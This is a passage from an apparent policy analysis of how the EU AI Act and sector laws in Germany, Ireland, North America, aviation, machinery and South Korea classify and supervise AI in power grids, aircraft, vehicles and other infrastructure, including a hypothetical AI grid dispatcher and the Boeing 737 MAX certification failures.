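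| Detection of unusual data patterns for an operator to check, for example as a basis for later improvements | No | It adds to the operator's information but has no direct safety function. |
| Warnings of coming outages, sent to the control centre | No | They are one precaution among several, and the system does not act by itself. |
| Forecasts of grid imbalance, for example over 15 minutes | No | There is no direct link between the system and potential harm. |
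| Demand forecasts used to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions. |

The two anomaly detectors are almost the same product. Both look for unusual patterns in operating data and leave the decision to a person. The most sensible way to distinguish them is by how soon someone must act on the output. An operator who must decide now whether to disconnect a city district has less chance to check the tool than an engineer who is revising next year's operating plan. But the European Commission mentions later improvements only as an example of what the excluded tool is for. It also excludes the tool partly because an operator checks the output, which is hard to reconcile with its general position that human involvement does not change whether a system's purpose falls within the category.

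Outage warnings are even harder to exclude. The Commission says an operator who receives one may switch loads to prevent the outage, which is a decision about load distribution. It points out that a false warning does not cause an outage. However, failing to warn of a real one is more dangerous. The Commission includes false negatives among the relevant failures in its chapter on products, but does not discuss them here.

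When a company first installs a warning tool, a missed warning leaves the grid no worse off than if the company had never bought it, which could be used to defend the exclusion. After two years, however, operators may have stopped looking for the signs themselves. On 14 August 2003, conventional alarm software that did not operate any switches failed in an Ohio control room, and the operators did not realise that their alarms had stopped. They missed the early line failures, and about two hours after the software failed, a cascade of failures cut off power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

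The European Commission describes how a faulty imbalance forecast can mislead the grid company and the market, so that power plants run at the wrong levels and the grid may become unstable enough to affect supply. The Commission still considers the link to harm too indirect. This is partly reasonable, because reserves and automatic controls exist to absorb forecasting errors, and human forecasters make them too. The argument is weaker if many companies use the same model and it errs in the same direction for all of them at once.

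The examples from other sectors do not settle which software counts as high-risk. Software that predicts a sewage overflow affecting drinking water is high-risk, but software that predicts a power cut is not. Maintenance detection is among the six protective functions, yet the Commission excludes its two examples of predictive maintenance, for roads and gas pipelines, from the high-risk category. It excludes the road tool partly because the system can function without it. Yet software that detects heavy loads on weak bridges is high-risk, and there the Commission treats the same fact as a sign that the software is an additional safety component, like an emergency button.

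Most of these results would make sense if the Commission were counting the steps between the software and the harm. A vendor would still have to guess how many steps are enough, and a wrong guess could hurt it even though guidelines are not law. *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, warns that market surveillance authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it needs to document its reasons.

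### Dangerous failures count for products but not for infrastructure

The main difficulty is that the European Commission reads the definition of a safety component in two ways. Its chapter on products includes an AI system that tunes combustion in household gas appliances to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the Commission would still treat the system as a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. For infrastructure, the Commission counts a system "only if it performs one of the following safety functions". An optimiser in a grid control room might therefore not count, even if a fault in it could cause a fire.

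The narrower reading has some support. Under Annex I, a system whose failure would be dangerous is high-risk only if the product also requires a third-party conformity assessment. Annex III has no such condition, so a test based only on whether failure is dangerous could make much of the software that runs a grid high-risk. Recital 55 also describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that directly protect it.

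The binding text supports the opposite reading. The Act's single definition of safety component includes failure, and legislators strengthened that part in July 2026, two months after the Commission published its draft. The rule on dangerous failures, Article 6(1b), is an exception to the exclusion for optimisers. That exclusion applies throughout the Act, so the exception is hard to confine to products. The recital explaining the new definition in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrows what counts as a safety function, but it does not suggest that dangerous failures should matter less in infrastructure.

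The Commission's focus on physical integrity suits bridges and pipes better than grids. Protective relays disconnect lines and generators before they burn out, so a blackout can leave nearly all the equipment undamaged, but people may still die. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City. The European Commission explains that the infrastructure category exists because failures could endanger life on a large scale and disrupt society. An AI system on a grid could do both without damaging any equipment.

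### An AI dispatcher that operates the switches

Suppose a transmission company, which runs the high-voltage grid, uses an AI dispatcher to reduce the cost of congestion. Congestion occurs when a full line keeps cheap power from reaching customers. The company then pays a plant on one side of the line to produce less and a more expensive plant on the other side to produce more. In Germany, managing congestion costs roughly €3 billion a year. Every few minutes, the AI dispatcher estimates how power will flow, chooses which breakers to open or close to route power around the full line, and sends the commands itself.

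Grid companies normally keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one line. For example, three identical lines that can carry 500 megawatts each might share 900 megawatts equally. If one fails, the other two carry 450 megawatts each and stay in service. If a dispatcher instead switches one line off to relieve congestion elsewhere, the other two are still within their limits, so the mistake might go unnoticed until another line fails. If lightning then takes out one of those two, the last line has to carry all 900 megawatts, and its relay disconnects it too.

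The dispatcher could also hurt someone directly. If it closed a breaker on a line where a crew was working, the crew's lives would depend on their earthing equipment and on locks that block remote commands.

The vendor could reasonably argue that the dispatcher is not high-risk. Its purpose is to reduce costs, and the Commission excludes software that optimises the cost and operation of infrastructure. Relays, interlocks and frequency controls protect the grid independently, and the Commission wants assessors to consider such backups. Recital 55 also describes safety components as systems that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, whereas the company might come to depend on the dispatcher for normal operation. Finally, if any software that could contribute to a blackout were a safety component, the category would include ordinary planning tools and no longer single out the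 systems that deserve most attention.

The opposing argument starts with the new provision on dangerous failures. The danger to the line crew seems enough on its own for the dispatcher to meet it. The exclusion for optimisers covers only systems used "solely" for aspects unrelated to safety, and a dispatcher that rejects every switching plan that would leave too little spare capacity is doing safety work, however it is marketed. It could also perform the fourth of the European Commission's protective functions, for which the Commission gives the example of AI that controls how infrastructure behaves and adjusts it accordingly.

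The Commission's road examples support this side most strongly, and they are relevant to electricity because a dispatcher manages power flows much as a traffic controller manages cars. Software that analyses traffic to improve its flow is not high-risk if it does not directly trigger changes in traffic management. An intelligent control system that makes decisions about traffic is high-risk, even though the Commission describes improved flow as a key advantage. The Commission justifies this by listing what a malfunction could cause, from blocked ambulances to collisions at busy junctions, although its general test for the same category looks to protective function.

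The case for high-risk status is stronger, because it rests on binding text and on the Commission's treatment of its closest example. The backups are a good reason to expect less harm, but the system still operates breakers rather than only giving advice. The vendor would still be the first to decide whether its own product is high-risk, and it has a financial interest in deciding that it is not.

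A provider cannot avoid the category just by having an operator approve each command. The vendor might still try, and could cite the Commission's exclusion of an assistant that recommends actions while predicting energy consumption. But approval may mean little in practice, since an operator who receives 40 proposals an hour has only 90 seconds for each, even if they do nothing else.

### Who would supervise the dispatcher

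The transmission company would be the first to examine the dispatcher. A 2017 EU operating guideline requires these companies to check, at least every 15 minutes, how losing important equipment would affect their grid. That check could catch the mistake with the three lines, unless it relied on the same faulty model or data as the dispatcher. The guideline concerns the state of the grid, so it does not require anyone to examine the vendor's training data.

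In Germany, that question would go to the network regulator. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it had taken on supervision of AI in critical infrastructure on 29 July, alongside its existing work on electricity networks. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), which implements the AI Act, makes the agency the AI authority unless the law names another. Authorities that already oversee products under Section A of Annex I also supervise the AI in them. The Bundesnetzagentur would therefore handle the dispatcher case, while another authority would handle AI in a power station's pressure equipment. A coordination centre at the agency can offer the other authorities its expertise on difficult cases if they ask.

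Even with both roles in one agency, some of the relevant knowledge remains elsewhere. The Bundesnetzagentur's energy work largely concerns network charges, access and security of supply, while authorities in the federal states oversee the technical safety of electricity installations. The Bundestag requires authorities to inform each other of planned measures that affect their responsibilities. It says AI supervisors must involve data protection, cybersecurity and competition authorities in particular. That list omits the technical safety authorities, although they may know the most about the effects of a breaker closing at the wrong time.

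Under German law, the AI authority can review the AI dispatcher before sale only if the vendor wants to test it under real conditions. The vendor must then submit a test plan, which the authority must approve if it meets the AI Act's conditions. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. This rule avoids needless delay for most software, but default approval is weak evidence that anyone has studied a plan for software that operates breakers on a live grid. The transmission company's own engineers would have to review it thoroughly.

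Ireland has divided AI supervision among existing regulators. The Law Society of Ireland's *Big news day for AI regulatory framework* lists the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, which regulates energy and water, among 15 designated authorities. Mondaq's *Ireland publishes blueprint for national AI enforcement* describes the government's February 2026 plan, which gave that regulator responsibility for AI in the energy sector. A central AI Office was also meant to have enforcement powers, but the government removed them in its June Bill and left the Office to coordinate, according to the law firm William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role*. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* has a section on reports from the sector authorities to the Office, which could help other industries learn from a grid failure.

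Germany and Ireland both rely on an energy regulator to supervise the dispatcher under the AI Act. This reduces the risk that an energy authority and an AI authority each assume the other has checked the system, but it does not provide staff who can assess a learned model. Germany can concentrate its specialists in one agency and lend them out, whereas Ireland needs some in every regulator or a way to share them. The high-risk duties for infrastructure do not begin until December 2027, so neither regulator has yet had to enforce them.

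### North America's rules for grid operators

The United States and Canada base their rules on grid companies' duty to keep the grid reliable. After the 2003 blackout, the US Congress made the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) mandatory. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards bind grid companies whatever software they use, so a company whose AI dispatcher overloads a line cannot defend itself by blaming the vendor.

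Some standards also apply to control rooms. Transmission operators must assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes, have a procedure for handling poor-quality analysis, and staff real-time operating positions with NERC-certified people. So a company could not simply replace its operators with the AI dispatcher, however well it performed. NERC's standards mostly cover equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. Like the critical-entity condition, this leaves out many small networks and home batteries, but a vendor can find out a line's voltage more easily than whether a customer has been confidentially designated a critical entity.

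In a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC surveyed the industry and took the position that human operators should have the final say. The paper is not binding, though the certification standard gives this position some legal support. The position is easiest to apply to tools that make recommendations. A person cannot approve each action when a grid has only seconds to avoid a collapse, and grid companies have long used automatic schemes that disconnect generators or customers in such cases.

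NERC's standard for those schemes is an example of how a dispatcher could be examined in advance. Before putting a new scheme into service, a company must submit the design to its reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area, and resolve any problems the coordinator finds. This is stricter than the AI Act, under which the vendor would assess its own system. But NERC defines these schemes as responding to "predetermined" conditions. An AI dispatcher chooses how to respond to conditions that its designers may never have listed, so a company could argue that the standard does not apply, and that argument gets stronger as the dispatcher is given more freedom.

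Since the white paper, NERC and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves its standards, have given much attention to AI as a consumer of electricity. In July 2024 about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia dropped off the grid almost at once after a fault on a transmission line. NERC investigated, and in September 2025 issued an alert with recommendations for connecting and operating such large loads. FERC has also strengthened the cybersecurity rules by approving a standard in June 2025 that requires companies to monitor traffic inside important control networks for unusual activity. This monitoring could reveal an intruder who had taken over the dispatcher, but it is less likely to reveal a bad decision by the dispatcher itself, because the command to open the wrong breaker would come from an authorised machine in the usual format.

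## Aircraft, trains, vehicles and machinery: passing AI requirements into sector law

A camera system that finds the runway in fog and the software behind a car's emergency brakes can both be high-risk under the AI Act, but the Act places almost no direct duties on the companies that make them. Aircraft, trains, road vehicles and, since July 2026, machinery come under Section B of Annex I, which leaves AI requirements to each sector's own rules.

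### How Section B works

Article 2(2) of the EU's AI Act, as amended in 2026, lists the few provisions that apply to Section B products. Article 6(1) sets the two conditions that make the AI high-risk, which are the same as for other products. Article 60a lets member states allow trials in real conditions. Articles 102 to 112 mostly amend other laws. The list leaves out the duties on training data, logs and human oversight, so they do not bind the manufacturer.

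The Act therefore affects these sectors mainly through its amendments to eight laws on aircraft, ships, trains and vehicles. Under these amendments, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. These requirements cover the system itself, including its accuracy and how people oversee it. They do not include some of the company's duties, such as quality management and incident reporting, although aviation and rail have their own rules on both.

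"Taken into account" is a weak instruction. It applies only when the Commission adopts a rule on AI, and for aviation the amending regulation sets no deadline for doing so. The Commission may also consider a requirement and decide it does not suit the sector. A court could probably strike down a rule if the Commission had ignored the AI requirements altogether, but would struggle to find that the Commission had given one of them too little weight.

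This freedom is justified because the Act's requirement for a safe stop suits a factory robot but not an aircraft on final approach, which cannot stop where it is. An aviation rule therefore has to specify what should take over from the AI and how quickly.

Under the new provision on trials, a member state can let a company test an AI system on public roads or railways to see whether it meets Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, even though those articles do not yet bind the company. The company and the sector's authority must first agree a test plan. Regulators could learn from such trials which requirements work in practice before writing them into law.

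### Aviation's AI rules

In 2024 the AI Act applied the Commission's duty to EU rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The 2026 amendment extended it to rules on crew training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The European Union calls this a technical correction, but it matters for systems such as those that monitor runways for debris.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs and drafts most of the rules that the Commission adopts. It published its first AI roadmap in 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act. By the second roadmap, in May 2023, EASA was already applying its early guidance to real projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the ordinary rules did not anticipate. The Act then gave a legal form to work that EASA had already begun. EASA presents its first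 proposed AI rules, published in November 2025, as a response to the Act's high-risk requirements.

EASA (2026) classifies AI systems by how they divide work with people. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, lists the sublevels. The last column of the table applies them to the runway camera.

| Level | Role of the AI | Runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Stores images for later study |
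| 1 | Assists a person (1A) or helps them to decide (1B) | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display, or advises whether to continue the landing |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with people | Steers towards the runway while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human involvement at the time; people can override it (3A) or cannot (3B) | Lands the aircraft with the pilot on the ground, or with no pilot |

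As in the nuclear regulators' scheme, the applicant must consider both the level and how much harm a failure could do. The 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2.

#### What an applicant must show

Aviation engineers, like nuclear ones, normally trace each software requirement to the code that implements it, which is impossible with a neural network. They also check that their tests have run all of the code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explains that this check doesn't work for neural networks either. Almost every input exercises the whole network to some degree, so a single test image can produce a perfect coverage score.

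EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which means evidence about how the company trained the model as well as how the finished model behaves. The maker of the runway camera would have to take roughly these steps:

- define the conditions in which the camera will work, such as visibility, sun angle, approach angle and type of runway;
- show that its images represent those conditions, that the labels are right, and that it kept the test images separate from the training images;
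- set performance targets, and calculate a limit on how much worse the model could do on new images than on the test images;
- test the model with noise, glare and other disturbances;
- demonstrate that the model behaves the same on the aircraft's small computer as it did on the large machines that trained it;
- explain the output well enough for a pilot to use it, and record data for accident investigators.

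This is much more specific than the AI Act, which requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. But specific demands can be hard to meet. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes EASA's demand for evidence that no safety gaps remain in the operating conditions. EASA suggests dividing the conditions into small cells and checking how much data falls into each. If the camera's maker described a landing with ten variables and split each into ten ranges, it would have ten billion cells to check. Most would contain no images, so the maker would need another argument that the model is safe there.

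Testing alone cannot close that gap. Aviation rules require the probability of the most serious failures to be below about one in a billion per flight hour. By the same statistics as in the nuclear example, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion failure-free flight hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

#### What EASA will not yet approve

For now, EASA keeps learned models out of the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will initially accept none at aviation's two highest software assurance levels, which cover failures that could destroy or nearly destroy an aircraft. A company also cannot claim a lower standard for a model just because it is a small part of a larger system. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone website, the 2025 proposal also excludes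 systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service.

An aircraft manufacturer needs approval before its aircraft can fly. If the aviation rules leave out a system, so that it has no accepted route to approval, it cannot fly unless EASA agrees special conditions for it. A grid company, by contrast, can switch on an AI dispatcher in its control room if the dispatcher falls outside the AI Act's category.

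Caution also has a drawback, because the excluded functions are the ones in which a better system might save the most lives. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications bring safety benefits that conventional methods could not achieve. Pilots' unions want even tighter limits. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and it opposes giving AI even limited authority where safety is at stake. Taken literally, that position would rule out Level 2. The association has a professional interest in the outcome, but its demand that AI meet the same standard as other aircraft systems is reasonable.

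#### Progress in 2026

EASA's AI rules are far from finished. Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The proposal contains only general standards, and a second proposal must connect them to the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from initial airworthiness to ground handling.

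Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent. The paper also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Industry committees in Europe and the United States are writing a joint technical standard on machine learning in aircraft. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists the standard as a draft in October, with publication planned for 31 December 2026.

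The US has no general AI law, and its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has instead chosen to learn from individual applications before setting general standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case in which Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose this function because a failure would do little harm, and it agreed with the FAA on what evidence would be enough. Working case by case is quicker than rewriting 17 sets of rules, and both the FAA and the company learn from a real product. But an agreement about altitude advice gives other companies little idea of what the FAA would require of a model that flies the aircraft, which makes it harder for them to plan.

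### Trains and road vehicles

Road vehicles have the more developed rules of the two. In 2022 the Commission adopted a regulation for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must show that they manage safety throughout the vehicle's life, supply evidence from simulations, test tracks and roads, and report safety problems once the vehicles are in use. The Commission did not have to take the AI Act's requirements into account, because the Act came two years later. It must now do so whenever it adopts new rules on AI safety components in vehicles.

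Most of the AI in today's cars performs simpler tasks. EU law requires new cars to have emergency braking and drowsiness warnings, among other systems, and many of these use models trained on camera images. Approval depends mainly on performance tests, which may require a car to brake for a dummy pedestrian at several speeds. Passing is good evidence that the brakes work for that dummy in that light, but it does not show whether the training images included people in wheelchairs or children at dusk. The AI Act's data requirement deals with this problem, so it would add a check that the existing tests lack.

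Rail has no comparable regulation for AI. Its main protection is a common method for assessing risk, which dates from 2013 and contains nothing specific to learned models. When a railway makes a significant change that affects safety, it must analyse the hazards and have an independent body assess the work. An AI system that detects obstacles on the track would go through this process, which is stricter than the self-assessment the AI Act allows for grid software because someone other than the supplier checks the analysis. But the railway first decides whether the change is significant, and the assessor has no agreed benchmark for how much training data is enough.

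### The Boeing 737 MAX

Section B rests on the assumption that sector regulators will understand the technology they regulate. The most serious recent failure of that assumption was in aviation, the sector with perhaps the strongest reputation for safety regulation.

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

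US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check designs on its behalf. The US Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that the FAA at first delegated about a third of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and eventually nearly nine in ten. The agency could not have done all this work itself. About 1,500 Boeing employees carried out delegated tasks, and the FAA office overseeing them had fewer than 50 staff.

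The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function" and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel did not blame delegation as such. The FAA's awareness was inadequate mainly because of a late change to MCAS. Boeing had first designed the system to move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, in rare high-speed manoeuvres. During flight testing in 2016, it extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The panel found that Boeing had not fully updated the safety documents it gave the FAA to reflect the change.

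According to the Inspector General, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided what training pilots needed did not. Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Information about the change failed to reach key staff even though they worked for a single regulator with full legal authority over the aircraft.

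Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the company had not tested this assumption with the several alarms a failed sensor would set off at once. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator, a delay the pilot judged catastrophic.

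In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's certification, so their expertise had provided less of a second check than it seemed to.

The AI Act would not have applied to MCAS, because MCAS followed fixed rules that engineers had written and the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Supporters of a general AI law could reply that the same failures are more likely with a learned model, whose behaviour is harder to work out from its documentation. They could also point to the Act's duties to manage foreseeable risks, tell users about a system's limits and let people override it, all of which are relevant to this accident.

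But aviation law already required Boeing to analyse what would happen if MCAS failed. Boeing got the analysis wrong, and the regulator did not notice. If the AI Act had applied through self-assessment, Boeing would have written another document based on the same mistaken assumptions about pilots. A second authority might have caught the problem if its own engineers had examined MCAS and asked why it relied on one sensor. Those engineers would have needed access to Boeing's data and a good knowledge of how airliners fly, which the FAA is already supposed to have.

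The accidents are therefore strong evidence against trusting a sector regulator just because it has long experience, but only weak evidence for a general law. The US Congress responded in December 2020 by strengthening the sector law. It now requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and further limits what the FAA may delegate before checking the assumptions about pilots.

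EASA's AI rules will need the same protection. Retraining a model can change its behaviour as much as Boeing's redesign changed MCAS, and leave less trace in the paperwork. EASA therefore plans to approve a fixed version of the model and require controlled, documented updates. EASA too depends on industry for expertise. The group that helped develop the 2025 proposal included Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the FAA, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Such involvement is normal in aviation and probably makes the rules more workable, but it also makes it more important that EASA has staff who can tell when a company's evidence is poor. EASA suggests that other regulators ask how much of the evidence they can review themselves and how much needs independent assessment.

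### Why legislators moved machinery

Suppose a manufacturer sells a packing robot with an AI camera that stops the arm when a worker comes too close. Under Section A, the manufacturer would have had to meet both the EU's machinery rules and the AI Act's high-risk requirements in full.

Industry groups argued that applying both machinery law and the AI Act meant doing the same work twice. Machinery law already requires a risk assessment, technical documentation, instructions, reliable controls and a way to stop the machine, and each has a counterpart in the AI Act. A manufacturer would also have to follow two sets of standards, and might have to reconcile two definitions of a safety component. The European Union cautiously accepted part of this argument, writing in the amending regulation that applying both laws "might lead to overlaps".

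The available cost figures do not show how serious the overlap was, because they cover all the AI requirements rather than only the share that repeats machinery law. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, which would be a heavy burden for a small manufacturer, although many machine makers already have such a system.

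Consumer and product-testing organisations have opposed taking sectors out of the Act's direct reach. They argue that a common set of requirements would break up into sector rules that differ in strength and arrive at different times, leaving workers and consumers less protected from the same AI fault in one product than in another. Testing organisations have an interest in keeping assessments because they earn money from them, but the worry about timing is reasonable, since aviation's AI rules are still unfinished after six years of work. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, notes that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

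The European Parliament adopted the amending law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The vote covered the whole package, which also postponed the high-risk duties and banned AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, so it does not measure support for the machinery transfer alone. Parliament had earlier wanted to move every Section A law, so the final text was a compromise.

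### What will replace the AI Act's requirements for machines

The instruction for machinery is much firmer than the one for aviation. The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect both the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act's.

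| | Aviation | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must do | Take the AI requirements into account if it adopts rules on AI | Adopt rules that reflect the AI requirements |
| Requirements covered | Those for the system itself | The same, plus quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting |
| Deadline | None | Rules must apply by 2 August 2028 |

If machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's own requirements would have applied to it from 2 August 2028 without further action by the Commission. The transfer therefore takes nothing away from the robot's users before that date. The danger is that the Commission will act later than that, leaving machinery without any AI-specific requirements in the meantime.

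The timetable is tight, and the high-risk duties have already been postponed once. Parliament and the member states' governments have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another two. The Commission would have to adopt the rules by about April 2027 to leave manufacturers a year to adapt after a full four-month objection period.

Until then, the main protection for the robot's users is machinery law itself. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It already has some provisions on machine learning:

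- A safety component with "self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning must go through an outside assessment.
- A machine of this kind must not act beyond its defined task and area of movement.
- Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must provide for keeping the data for a year.

The outside assessment is the strongest of these protections, but its scope is unclear. The manufacturer trains the robot's camera on images at the factory, and the model then stays fixed. If "self-evolving" covers only systems that keep changing in use, the camera may not need an outside assessment under this provision. Because the AI Act's high-risk category requires such an assessment, the camera might then fall outside that category, and therefore outside the new delegated acts. The Commission could remove much of this doubt by clearly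 explaining "self-evolving".

Manufacturers can also follow standards written for the AI Act. The amending regulation treats a high-risk system that meets them as complying with the matching machinery requirements until machinery has AI standards of its own. However, most of the AI Act standards do not exist yet. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises that in the meantime manufacturers must assess risks against current technical standards, and should consider the latest science and technology to limit their liability. A revised EU directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, makes it clearer that makers of defective software can be liable for injuries. This gives the robot's maker a reason to test carefully, but liability compensates a worker only after an injury.

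In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission still uses machinery as an ordinary example of an Annex I product and does not mention the transfer. Much of this can stay, because whether AI in a machine is high-risk still depends on Article 6(1). But the Commission also states that products meeting the criteria are subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. This is no longer true of machinery, so a manufacturer that relied on the draft might prepare for the wrong law.

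### Overlaps that remain in Section A

Lifts, medical devices, pressure equipment and the other products in Section A remain there. For these products, the Commission can use the equivalence clause to limit AI requirements that a product law already covers.

For an AI sensor that stops a lift's doors from closing on someone, the Commission would compare the AI Act with the lifts directive one requirement at a time. It might find that the directive already covers the risk of the doors failing to stop, and limit the AI Act's risk management duty for that sensor. The directive has no rule on whether the training images included small children, so the AI Act's data requirement would remain. The Commission cannot use the clause to remove the duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. Parliament or the member states' governments can block a proposed limit within three months,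 or six if either asks for more time.

Two other measures could reduce the work without removing any requirement. The Commission must ask Europe's standards bodies for standards that help manufacturers meet the AI Act and the relevant product law together. The Act already permits combining the two sets of risk and quality procedures, and the Commission must publish guidelines on how to do this by 1 August 2027.

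The equivalence clause and the machinery transfer both depend on the Commission meeting a deadline. If it is late with the equivalence decisions for lifts, the AI Act's requirements stay in force and manufacturers may do some work twice. A delay to the machinery rules would instead leave the risk with the worker beside the packing robot, because the robot could be sold without anyone having to show that its camera system was trained on suitable images.

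## South Korea and Montana: general AI laws that name infrastructure

The EU's AI Act leaves reactors out of its infrastructure category and affects aircraft and trains only through sector law. South Korea's general AI law directly names nuclear facilities, energy and transport. To limit duplication, it treats some companies that comply with another law as also complying with the AI law. The US state of Montana has a much shorter law with a similar provision.

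### High-impact AI in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its counterpart to the EU's high-risk category is "high-impact" AI. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and works in a listed area. Three of the areas matter most here:

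- the supply of energy;
- the safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities;
- the major operations and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems.

The transport entry takes its terms from South Korea's Traffic Safety Act, which covers road vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft. The Framework Act's category is simpler than the EU's because it has no test for safety components and no condition about critical entities. But its phrase "significantly affect" is vague. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of the detailed rules, lists the severity and frequency of the risks and the characteristics of the sector as factors for companies to consider.

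The company that supplies the AI first decides whether its system qualifies. If it is unsure, it can ask the science minister, who normally has 30 days to answer and can take another 30. The EU's AI Act gives vendors no comparable way to get a ruling. The ministry also publishes guidelines with examples, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* records that it revised them one week after the Korean Act took effect.

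A company that supplies high-impact AI must tell users in advance that its product relies on such AI. It must also:

- manage risks throughout the system's life;
- explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, as far as is technically possible;
- protect users;
- have people supervise the system;
- document these measures and keep the records for five years.

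The company must post the main points of these measures at its premises or on its website, with the name and contact details of whoever supervises the AI. It may leave out trade secrets. This disclosure is sensible for hiring software, but a reactor operator may have good security reasons not to publish who supervises its control system.

### Who has the duties, and what happens if they ignore them

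The Act applies to developers and to businesses that use someone else's AI to offer a product or service. Shin & Kim (2026), a Korean law firm, explains that mere users have no duties. A power company could count as a user, because it receives the vendor's AI, or as a business covered by the Act, because it supplies electricity with the AI's help. The ministry's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, suggests that a business that only runs a system it has bought still needs a plan for the risks, though it can adopt the developer's plan if it makes no major change to the system.

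A power company that builds its own controller is harder to classify. If selling electricity does not count as offering an AI product or service, the company may have no duties for that controller. The EU's AI Act would treat the company as both provider and deployer.

South Korea's fines are low, and an order to stop is a more serious threat to a company. According to *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, the science minister can investigate a breach of the safety duties and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is less than a large reactor earns from an hour of electricity sales. The same maximum applies to a company that fails to notify users. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or, for a large company,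 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is more.

For now, the ministry is unlikely to issue even an order, because it announced a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines, with exceptions for very serious cases such as loss of life. Until at least late January 2027, it would probably investigate an AI system that controls a power plant only after a very serious accident.

### When sector law counts as compliance

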